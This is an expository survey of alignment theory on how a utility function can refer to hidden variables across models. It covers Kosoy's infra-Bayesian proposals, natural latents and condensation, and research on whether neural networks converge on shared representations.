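Kosoy proposes attaching the translation to every hypothesis. In her scheme, the reward function R is defined on the states of a single core model. Each hypothesis has its own states, perhaps far more than the core model has, and comes with an interpretation map ι that assigns each of them to a core state. The reward for a hypothesis's state z is R(ι(z)). Because a hypothesis can't enter the agent's prior without such a map, the agent can evaluate any model it comes to believe. A helper that received a person's prior would also receive the maps.

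The map has to fit the core model's predictions. Suppose the models use ordinary probabilities, the core states are "happy" and "not happy", and in the core model cooking the friend dinner makes her happy with probability 0.8. A hypothesis might describe her by her hormone levels, and its map would count some of these levels as happy. The map is acceptable only if the hypothesis assigns those levels a total probability of 0.8 after dinner. The same must hold for every other action and for the agent's observations.

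Under this rule, though, the agent can't learn anything about what makes her happy. Every hypothesis in its prior gives dinner a 0.8 probability of making her happy, so no evidence could convince it that she hates its cooking.

Kosoy therefore leaves the core model underspecified. She uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she developed with Alexander Appel, which replaces single probability distributions with sets of distributions, called credal sets. For example, the core model might require only that the probability that she is happy after dinner is between 0.1 and 0.9. A hypothesis is acceptable if its prediction, once interpreted, falls in that range.

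Suppose there are two such hypotheses. According to one, dinner makes her happy with probability 0.8. According to the other, she is allergic to something in the recipe, and the probability is 0.3. An agent that finds them equally likely expects 0.55 from cooking and 0.6 from doing nothing, so it doesn't cook. Then a neighbour cooks her the same dish and she smiles. She smiles with probability 0.9 when happy and 0.3 when not, so the smile had a probability of 0.78 under the first hypothesis and 0.48 under the allergy hypothesis. The probability of the first rises to 0.78/1.26, or about 0.62. The expected utility of dinner is now

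0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.61

and the agent cooks. It has learned something about her happiness without ever observing it.

Each of these hypotheses gives exact probabilities, so the agent reasons in the ordinary Bayesian way. Kosoy also allows imprecise hypotheses. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis puts the probability of happiness after dinner somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, 0.5, and does nothing, whereas an agent that used the midpoint, 0.7, would cook. Wyeth and Hutter, who use the same worst-case rule for programs that stop predicting, remark that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

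A core model that is too strict can exclude the true model of the world. For example, a program that only draws smiles at random has a single state, which would have to count as always happy or always unhappy. Neither label fits a friend who smiles with probability 0.66, so the prior can't include the program unless somebody adds a variable for her mood.

If the core model is too loose, it allows wrong interpretations. Suppose it doesn't specify how often unhappy people smile. Then the hypothesis about company can come with a map that counts "in company" as happy and "alone" as unhappy. If the core model doesn't specify how happy people behave either, another copy of the same hypothesis can come with the reverse map. Both copies predict the same observations, so the agent can't use evidence to choose between them and has to rely on its prior. Kosoy leaves open how much an agent can be guaranteed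 to learn in such cases.

### Rewards that an experiment could check

Kosoy had studied this ambiguity in 2019, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In her simplest example, the agent has two actions and sees the same thing whatever it does. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a hidden state worth 1 and the second to a hidden state worth 0. Under the other, the actions' effects are swapped. The starting state is worth ½. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would collect a total of 9.5. An agent that finds the two equally likely can expect only 5 and will never learn to do better.

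A designer can't use an averaged function like u′ to measure how much the agent loses through ignorance. The function assigns ½ to every history, so under u′ even an agent that knew the truth could get no more than 5.

She solves this by attaching rewards to what a state would lead the agent to observe. An instrumental state is the full set of probabilities for the agent's future observations under every course of action it might take. Each state of each model has exactly one instrumental state, so a reward function on instrumental states applies to every model without anyone having to choose an interpretation map.

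The reward function must also meet another condition: if a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. Kosoy proves that for any continuous reward function of this kind, the agent could carry out some experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state the agent started in. The experiment may do damage. In one of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the machinery thrash about and ruins the paperclips.

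In the friend's case, suppose the agent can observe only whether she smiles. Her instrumental state is then the probability p that she will smile, which is 0.9 if she is happy and 0.3 if she isn't. Only one reward function respects averages and gives these two states 1 and 0:

R(p) = (p − 0.3) / 0.6

The program that only draws smiles has p = 0.66 and gets a reward of 0.6. In the program about company, the reward is 1 when she is in company and 0.2 when she is alone, which also averages 0.6. The model with moods gives 0.6 too, so all three rewards are equal even though the models have no variables in common.

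But a drug that forces her to smile makes p equal to 1, and R(1) is about 1.17, more than the reward for real happiness. If the agent can observe only smiles, a reward on instrumental states can only reward smiling. An agent that could also ask her how she felt might be able to tell a drugged friend from a happy one. Her instrumental state would then involve several probabilities, and the values for "happy" and "not happy" would no longer determine the value of every other state.

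*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers filling in the missing values by choosing either the function that varies least or the one with the shortest description. Kosoy notes that the first usually doesn't give a unique answer, and she leaves both for future research. She also sees no reason why de Blanc's map should produce a reward function that respects averages.

Instrumental rewards exclude some things that people seem to value. Two situations must get the same reward if no experiment could tell them apart. Death is a harder case, which Kosoy illustrates with a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by blocking the bullets with its own body. The simplest way to represent death is as a single observation that repeats for ever. All outcomes after the robot's death then share one instrumental state and one reward, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves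 the client to one that doesn't. Kosoy discusses ways round this, such as having the agent rely on an outside adviser in dangerous situations, but hadn't worked out the mathematics.

### Valuing computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021) also object to interpretation maps in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They consider agents that favour simple hypotheses. A map from quantum fields to paperclips takes a lot of information to write down, so such an agent will favour hypotheses with short maps, whether or not those hypotheses are true. Once a hypothesis includes a map, it also takes little extra information to add a strange law about paperclips, for example that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. And a powerful being in a hypothetical universe could arrange the matter there so that a very short map made that universe look like ours. If the agent came to believe that it lived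 there, the being could manipulate it.

Kosoy and Appel propose assigning value to computations instead. Each hypothesis implies something about which programs the universe in effect runs, whatever physical states the hypothesis uses. Suppose a designer wants an agent to value diamonds. She chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined and writes a program that simulates that theory. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the part of the simulation that produces it. A hypothesis about quantum fields and one about everyday objects can both imply that the universe runs that part, so the agent can compare them without a map from one to the other.

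The designer still has to choose the theory of physics. Definitions of diamond by hardness and by molecular structure might agree in our universe but not in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no fact that makes one of them right. They suggest that a formal version of human values might use the "theory of people" implicit in the brain, which would first have to be extracted.

Their method also puts a strange restriction on values. An agent can establish that the universe runs a given program but can never rule it out, because a closer look might reveal the program at a smaller scale. The mathematics therefore works only if an additional computation never makes things worse. This implies that no world can be worse than one in which everything has been destroyed, although most people can imagine worlds of suffering that they would consider worse. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the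 theory. One possibility she and Appel raise is that people don't reason the way the theory describes.

### Which beliefs belong to the meaning?

The constructions that carry an existing utility function into other models start from different information and use different tests.

| Construction | What the designer supplies | What makes a correspondence right |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's descriptions | A description of each valued variable, and a way of matching it | The variable fits the description |
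| De Blanc's translation | A utility function on one finite-state model | Each model can simulate the other |
| Kosoy's core model | A core model with rewards, and a prior over hypotheses with maps | The interpreted predictions stay within the core model's limits |

The medieval physician is a good test case for all of them. He would bleed a feverish child to restore the balance of humours. Suppose that he, or an AI acting for him, adopts a model with viruses instead of humours.

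If a designer using Hibbard's method describes the imbalance as "the hidden condition that causes the fever", the agent will find the infection and try to cure it. If she adds "and that bleeding relieves", nothing will fit the description. Both descriptions match what the physician believes.

De Blanc's method would probably match a healthy child in the new model to a child with balanced humours in the old one, because neither has a fever. But the models disagree about bleeding a feverish child, which restores the balance in the old model and leaves the child feverish and short of blood in the new one. The method can reduce this mismatch by counting the bled child as partly balanced, which would give the AI some reason to bleed her. It weighs every disagreement by its size, and cannot distinguish the physician's concern about the fever from the physician's false belief about the cure.

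With Kosoy's method, the result depends on the core model. If bleeding restores the balance in the core model, no hypothesis that is accurate about both fever and bleeding can enter the prior. If the core model doesn't specify the effect of bleeding, a hypothesis about viruses can enter the prior, with "infected" counting as "unbalanced", and the agent can learn that bleeding doesn't help.

So somebody has to decide which of the physician's beliefs are part of what he means by "balance" and which are mistakes about it. Hibbard's designer decides this when she writes the description, and Kosoy's designer does so when she chooses what to leave open. De Blanc's program uses a sum of divergences instead. Wentworth, in his work on natural latents, tries to base the decision on the structure of the world.

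## Do natural abstractions tell us what latent variables refer to?

Two models can make the same predictions with different internal variables, as the three programs that predicted a friend's smile did. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the general point that two scientific theories could predict all the same possible observations and still differ on what lies behind them. No experiment would then favour one theory's hidden entities over the other's, or show which entity in the first theory matches which in the second.

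Statisticians meet this difficulty when they ask whether a model is identifiable, meaning that data could in principle determine its latents. Suppose a model explains a toddler's behaviour by two independent latents, hunger h and tiredness t, each following a standard bell curve. A second model could use these latents instead:

u = (h + t)/√2 and v = (h − t)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow standard bell curves. Anyone who knows u and v can work out h and t, so the second model can make exactly the same predictions as the first. But a helper that wanted to reduce the toddler's hunger would find no single variable for it in the second model.

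Data can separate the latents under mild conditions if the observations are weighted sums of them. One of those conditions rules out bell curves. But if the latents can combine in any way, a modeller can stretch them into bell curves, mix them as above and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) say in *Mechanistic Independence* that the latents then can't be identified without further assumptions, and trace this result to papers from 1999 and 2019.

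Researchers have found many assumptions that help, such as knowing the order of events or having several views of the same object. Matthes and colleagues restrict how the latents act. In their simplest theorem, each true latent changes its own separate set of pixels in an image and can't be split into smaller parts that do the same. If a learned model has the same number of latents, and they also act on separate pixels, it must recover the true ones, apart from their names and scales. Other versions allow some overlap, such as one object casting a shadow on another. All these theorems place conditions on both models. Someone who wants an AI to understand her concept of a tree would prefer a condition she can check in her own model alone.

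### The natural abstraction hypothesis

People with different brains understand one another fairly well. Children can learn a new word from a handful of examples, even though a parent who points at an oak and says "tree" could mean its bark, its left half or the oak together with the cloud behind it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) infers that a child does nearly all the narrowing down of possible meanings before hearing the word. It also cites similarities between the internal representations of different neural networks.

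The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners form roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth usually uses trees as an example. What someone learns from the oaks in one forest also holds in the next, and a learner without the concept of an oak would have to relearn it for every tree. If the things people value are natural abstractions, people's latent variables for them refer to something in the world, and an AI that predicts the world well will probably have variables for them too.

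Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the hypothesis in 2023 and found that Wentworth's mathematics did not yet support much of it. His theorems at the time held only in an infinite limit, which no real learner reaches. They also didn't show that different minds would arrive at the same abstractions, and there had been few experiments. Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the work in the same month, thought the technical ideas were oversold. The 2025 paper is the most developed answer to these criticisms so far, but it addresses the narrower question of when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the first agent's concept.

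### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These could be the oaks in two forests. An observable here can be any variable that both agents already have, even the positions of molecules that nobody sees. Alice explains the observables with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob explains them with a latent Λᴮ. There are three conditions:

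- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** The observables are independent of each other once the latent is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). This must hold for both agents' latents.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable alone is enough to recover the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Only Alice's latent has to meet this condition.

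The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its picture, because any patch shows the colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Real latents usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory measures the errors in bits. The entropy H(Y | X) is how uncertain someone who knows X still is about Y, on average. It is 0 if X determines Y, and 1 bit if Y is a fair coin toss unrelated to X. The redundancy errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). The mediation error is the mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), which is how much X₁ still reveals about X₂ to someone who knows Λ.

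The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them. Then X₁ and X₂ each contain full information about Λ′. If Λ lacked any of this shared information, X₁ and X₂ would still be correlated given Λ, so Λ must determine Λ′.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem in the language of entropy, which allows a short proof of the approximate version. The claim for two observables is

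H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Someone who knows Λ may still be uncertain about Λ′. Learning X₁ would remove part of this uncertainty and leave at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The part removed is the information X₁ gives about Λ′, which can't exceed the information it gives about X₂ and Λ′ together. X₁ gives I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) of information about X₂, and once X₂ is known, it can add at most H(Λ′ | X₂) about Λ′. Adding the limits on the two parts gives the bound.

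If Alice's latent is natural, she can apply the theorem with her latent as Λ′ and Bob's as Λ. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines hers, whatever else his model contains. If his latent is natural too, hers also determines his, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't get this guarantee from any other kind of latent. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, which is allowed because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

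This second result covers what Alice can guarantee for every possible Bob, including one whose concept of an oak is just a list of every oak in one forest. A real AI is unlikely to have such strange concepts, so concepts that aren't natural latents may still translate into its model. But Alice would need some other reason to expect that they will.

### Temperature and coins

The standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Temperature also mediates between the regions, because the molecules collide chaotically and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the details of one region from those of the other.

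This explains why the cook and the helper in the earlier soup example should be able to understand each other. If the helper's variables account for everything that two spoonfuls of soup have in common, those variables must determine the temperature. The cook may think in degrees and the helper in average energy per molecule. The theorem allows either scale, since each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a numerical example with a coin whose bias Carol doesn't know. She considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

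They calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain for only about 6% of possible coins, each of which contributes up to one bit. For someone who knows the bias, the general form of the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median at about 0.12 bits, because it includes the redundancy error twice. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

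The median is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because two batches have much more in common than which side won. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent. For Carol's coin, though, the approximation is fairly loose. Adding a second batch to the first narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, a gain of half a bit of information, however long the batches are.

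### What a utility function would gain

Suppose that every input to Alice's utility function u is a natural latent over observables about which she and Bob agree. Then there is a function g with Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ), and Bob can use his own model to maximise the expected value of u(g(Λᴮ)). This g is the interpretation map that was missing from Wentworth's dilemma. If the conditions hold exactly, there is also no question of which map is right, because Alice's latent equals f₁(X₁), and so any two maps that satisfy the equation give the same value in every case that can occur.

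The theorem suggests a way to separate what the medieval physician means by "balance" from his mistakes about it. He and a modern doctor can agree on what symptoms an untreated child with a fever will have in the morning (X₁) and in the evening (X₂). If his "balance of humours" is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, the doctor's variables determine it, and it amounts to whether the child is ill. His belief that bleeding restores the balance doesn't affect this result, because the theorem covers only observables on which the two agree, and they disagree about what bleeding does.

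That is a better rule than leaving the decision to a designer. But somebody has to choose the symptoms as the observables, and the result can depend heavily on such choices. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide up what they observe.

In the example of the friend who may be happy, the agent has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about her mood before seeing her. One glimpse reduces this only to 0.68 bits, so her happiness is far from redundant across two glimpses. The two glimpses also have no exact natural latent. Such a latent would require a function of the first glimpse that always equals some function of the second, and the glimpses would have to be independent given that shared value. She might smile both times, once or not at all, so the two functions always agree only if they are constant, and her smiles are still correlated given a constant.

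Now suppose that her mood lasts all day and the agent sees her twenty times in the morning and twenty times in the afternoon. Given her mood, each smile is independent of the others. The observations from either half of the day then leave only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about her mood. Grouping the observations this way makes her happiness very nearly a natural latent over the two halves, even though nothing about her has changed.

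Even in this favourable case, the theorem only covers how the observables usually behave. If a helper gives her a drug that forces her to smile all day, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) will both indicate that she is happy. A richer set of observables would offer some protection. If X₁ is how much she smiles and X₂ is what she writes in her diary, the drug will make f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) differ, and the helper could take the difference as a sign that the latent no longer works as it did.

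Some values look like poor candidates for natural abstractions however the variables are grouped. Suppose a parent gives each of two children a large or a small slice of cake, choosing each size by a separate coin toss, and the division is fair if the slices are the same size. Someone who sees one slice still has a full bit of uncertainty about fairness, because fairness depends on how the slices compare, so it isn't redundant across them. A helper whose model includes both slices can compute whether they match, so fairness is translatable here without being natural. It is harder to say which of the many functions of the two slices the parent cares about, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Fairness might be redundant across other things, such as how loudly each child complains, but complaints are an unreliable sign of unfairness because children also complain about fair divisions.

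Wentworth and Lorell's examples are all physical or statistical. Besides gases, coins and dice, they describe systems that conserve one quantity over time while everything else becomes scrambled, so the conserved quantity is a natural latent between the early and late states. A person's temperament might be such a quantity. But nobody has yet shown that happiness, fairness or anything else people care about for its own sake satisfies the conditions for a natural latent closely enough to be useful.

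The guarantee is also about information, not computation. Bob's latent may determine Alice's the way an encrypted message determines its contents, in which case g exists but Bob can't use it. Bob could also know that g exists without knowing what it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

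The theorem now covers approximate cases, which were one of the main gaps criticized in 2023. The paper offers only an informal argument that different minds converge. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it, so a system that has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel should tend to represent the natural latent. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. The argument is plausible, but it describes the pressures on a learner without proving what any learner does, and it applies only where natural latents exist.

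### A proof that failed and came back

How often natural latents exist is partly a mathematical question, and one public attempt to answer it failed. Wentworth and Lorell had worked with two kinds of natural latent. A deterministic one satisfies redundancy as defined above. A stochastic one satisfies a weaker condition, that someone who knows X₁ would learn nothing more about the latent from X₂, and vice versa. Someone who knows both might still be uncertain about the latent.

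A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example that Wentworth endorsed. In the example, a bathroom mirror fogs up and your skin loses its goose pimples at about the same temperature. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the temperature exactly. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, and whether it is above or below the point where the mirror fogs is a coarser, deterministic one.

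Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They offered a bounty for a proof, and in August 2025 they announced that they had found one themselves. They first resampled the latent, replacing its value with one drawn at random from its distribution given X₂. The new latent depends on X₂ alone, so it satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. They had already proved a lemma showing that resampling increases the other redundancy error by at most a constant factor. In the rest of the proof, they looked for latents whose three errors could not all be reduced together, and merged any latent values that led to the same predictions.

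The lemma was false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a family of probability distributions in which resampling could make the error any number of times larger. A simpler case shows how rare events can do this. Suppose a house has two alarms. Half the time both ring. Otherwise neither rings, except that with a tiny probability s the second rings alone. The latent is the result of a fair coin toss when both ring, and tails otherwise.

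Someone who hears only the first alarm already knows everything the alarms could reveal about the latent. Someone who hears only the second is occasionally misled, and the total redundancy error is about s bits. Now resample the latent using the second alarm. In the rare cases where the second alarm rings alone, the new latent comes up heads half the time. For someone who hears only the silent first alarm, heads is then possible but extremely unlikely, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises such surprises heavily. The error becomes approximately

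s · (½ · log₂(1/(2s)) + 0.22)

This is about ten times the original error when s is 10⁻⁶ and about fifty times when s is 10⁻³⁰, and the ratio grows without limit as s shrinks.

Wentworth and Lorell were at first more than 80% confident that the flaw invalidated a large part of their theory. They considered measuring errors only by their effect on predictions of the observables. They also conjectured that the error from imposing two conditions in turn is never more than the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. Lorell's numerical tests refuted the general conjecture, but he and Wentworth proved it for the two redundancy conditions with help from a language model.

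Gillen and Harwood instead looked for deterministic latents that are always available. One is a copy of X₁, which mediates perfectly and whose only error is the remaining uncertainty about X₁ given X₂. Another is a constant, which is perfectly redundant and whose only error is the mutual information between the observables. So a copy works well when the observables are nearly identical, and a constant when they are nearly independent. In the distributions they tested numerically, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the error of the best stochastic one, which suggested that the theorem was true even though its proof was wrong.

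*Redux* (Lorell, 2026) announced a proof of the conjecture. Lorell produced it with language models over about a month and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It establishes that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other contributors lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and reported a proof that it can't be below 1.948. One of them had written his own formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement, without AI, and he confirmed that the proof covers it. A stronger version of the conjecture, which also requires the deterministic latent's mediation error to be no larger than the stochastic one's, is false.

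A constant of 96 is still too large to be much use in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry. The proof is also too tangled for anyone to have learned much from it, and Lorell says he hasn't gone through its internals carefully himself.

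The lemma's failure doesn't affect the translation theorems in *Natural Latents*. That paper uses the deterministic definition of redundancy from the start, and the inequality given earlier follows from basic facts about entropy, without resampling. For a year, however, the failure left in doubt whether the many stochastic latents that researchers might find in data, such as the temperature in the bathroom, would lead to latents that the theorems cover.

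### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables under consideration. But human concepts overlap and nest, which Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for. Levine presents condensation as another approach to the question of whose latent variables a recovered model uses.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible. Suppose that questions about fluid mechanics and questions about animal populations each take ten pages to answer, and that both sets of pages include the same four-page introduction to differential equations. The table shows how many pages the clerk fetches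 under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate notebooks, 10 pages each | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One combined notebook, 16 pages | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Shared notebook of 4 pages, two others of 6 pages each | 10 | 10 | 16 |

Only the third arrangement is best for every visitor, and it is also the one that gives differential equations their own notebook. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and their size is measured in entropy instead of pages. The latents needed to answer a set of questions have at least as much entropy as the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two entropies are equal for every set of questions.

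Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, report Eisenstat's result that two people who find perfect condensations of the same variables will have matching concepts. In a perfect condensation, every latent can be recovered from any one of the variables it contributes to, which is a form of redundancy, and the latents account for all the dependence between those variables. More exactly, a latent in one person's system and all the broader latents above it are together determined by the corresponding group of latents in the other's. Another of Eisenstat's theorems covers imperfect condensations, in which some of the information in a concept may end up in neighbouring concepts.

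Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters that in turn form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does well on questions about the first few points, but very badly on questions about only the last few, because it has to bring in all the points before them. A model with latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the clusters' common shape does well for most sets of points. Gillen and Chiang also show that natural latents are a special case of condensation. A natural latent can be made into a condensation by adding nothing else at the shared level, and the matching theorem for natural latents then follows from Eisenstat's theorem.

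The cake example shows a limit of condensation, because no arrangement of notebooks is best for every visitor. Suppose the three questions are how big the first slice is, how big the second is and whether the division was fair. Each answer contains one bit, but all three together contain only two, because the third answer follows from the first two. If the clerk keeps a notebook for each answer, a visitor with all three questions gets three bits when two would be enough. Keeping notebooks only for the slices fixes this, but then a visitor who asks only about fairness gets two bits instead of one. Demski notes that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible. He adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every matching notebook is hard to justify except by the results it gives.

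According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain how agents can share concepts without assuming this. Demski remarks that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet achieve this, since it too gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

Condensation makes the starting point more explicit. Demski suggests reading the variables that a condensation organises as questions somebody wants answered, and these variables may already be concepts instead of raw observations. Two agents are guaranteed matching latents only if they start with the same questions. A mother may want to know whether her daughter is flourishing, while an AI's only question is what the daughter will buy next. Even if both organised their answers perfectly, Eisenstat's theorem would not guarantee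 that the AI has a latent for what the mother cares about.

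## If an AI has our concepts, is the problem solved?

To help a mother whose daughter lives abroad, an AI needs a variable in its model that matches what the mother means by "flourishing". Somebody also has to locate that variable, specify it precisely and make it the AI's target. The theorems about natural latents and condensation concern only the match, and they derive it from assumptions about both the mother's model and the AI's. Researchers can also check whether different trained neural networks represent the world in similar ways.

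### Do different networks represent the world alike?

A neural network converts each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called its representation. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, with no position meaning the same thing in both, so researchers compare the networks by checking which inputs each one treats as similar.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Their main measure of convergence is the overlap between nearest neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, the vision model picks the ten most similar images, and the language model picks the ten captions most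 similar to that image's caption. The score is the average share of picks that match, which would be 1 if the models always agreed and about 0.01 if they picked at random.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did best on a range of standard tasks also had the most similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. However, the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two nearest neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

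They also proved a theorem about an idealised world. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together or at unrelated times. The best representation for this task makes the similarity of a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

This measures how much more likely a is when b is nearby. If images and captions are both one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on images and one trained on captions will then learn the same similarities.

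The one-to-one condition excludes the latents that make the pointers problem hard. A photograph of a friend smiling out of politeness may look the same as one of her smiling because she is happy, so photographs are not a one-to-one record of her moods. Huh and colleagues accept that the theorem fails when observations lose information, and give the example of the written statement "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that in such cases two models will agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

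### What exactly converges?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) warned in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures make large networks look alike even when they have nothing in common. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes every pair of inputs and compares how similar their representations are in one network with how similar they are in the other. When the representations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

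To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted a real score only to the extent that it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart inputs are.

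*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the comparison of nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a much larger collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million images, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew.

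The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was always 1% of the total. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to between 100 and 250 words. Among the 55 language models they tested, the recent ones did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on two tests that Huh and colleagues had used.

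*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had mixed up two differences, because their local measure looked at which inputs are related while their global measures looked at numerical distances. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two networks share. Agreement on the links generally rose with capability, even after the correction for chance, but it weakened when the linked inputs also had to be similar distances apart.

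In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues tried to reconcile these results. They point out that some of the measures are stricter than others. For example, squaring every distance in a network leaves all its lists of neighbours unchanged but can lower its CKA with another network. So two networks can pass one test and fail a stricter one.

Shi and colleagues also found problems with the individual tests. In You and colleagues' measure, about 88% of the links that networks share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats a local one. The correction for chance may have removed a real trend. In one family of language models, it turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its sign. They consider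 it an open question whether networks converge globally.

They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller distance in a larger collection. This explains the drop, but it doesn't show that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions. Such distinctions matter for a helper, for example the one between a happy smile and a polite one.

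### Shared reality or shared data?

Even where networks converge, they may be converging on a human record of the world rather than the world itself. They learn from photographs and text that people made, mostly about things of roughly human size that people found worth recording. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the record, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. A learner with different senses, or one working at a very different scale, might divide the world into different concepts.

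Some of the similarity also comes from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models' similarity must come from their architecture and shared inputs, not from learning. The comparison may exaggerate how much training reduces similarity, because CKA scores for unrelated networks depend on the shape of their representations.

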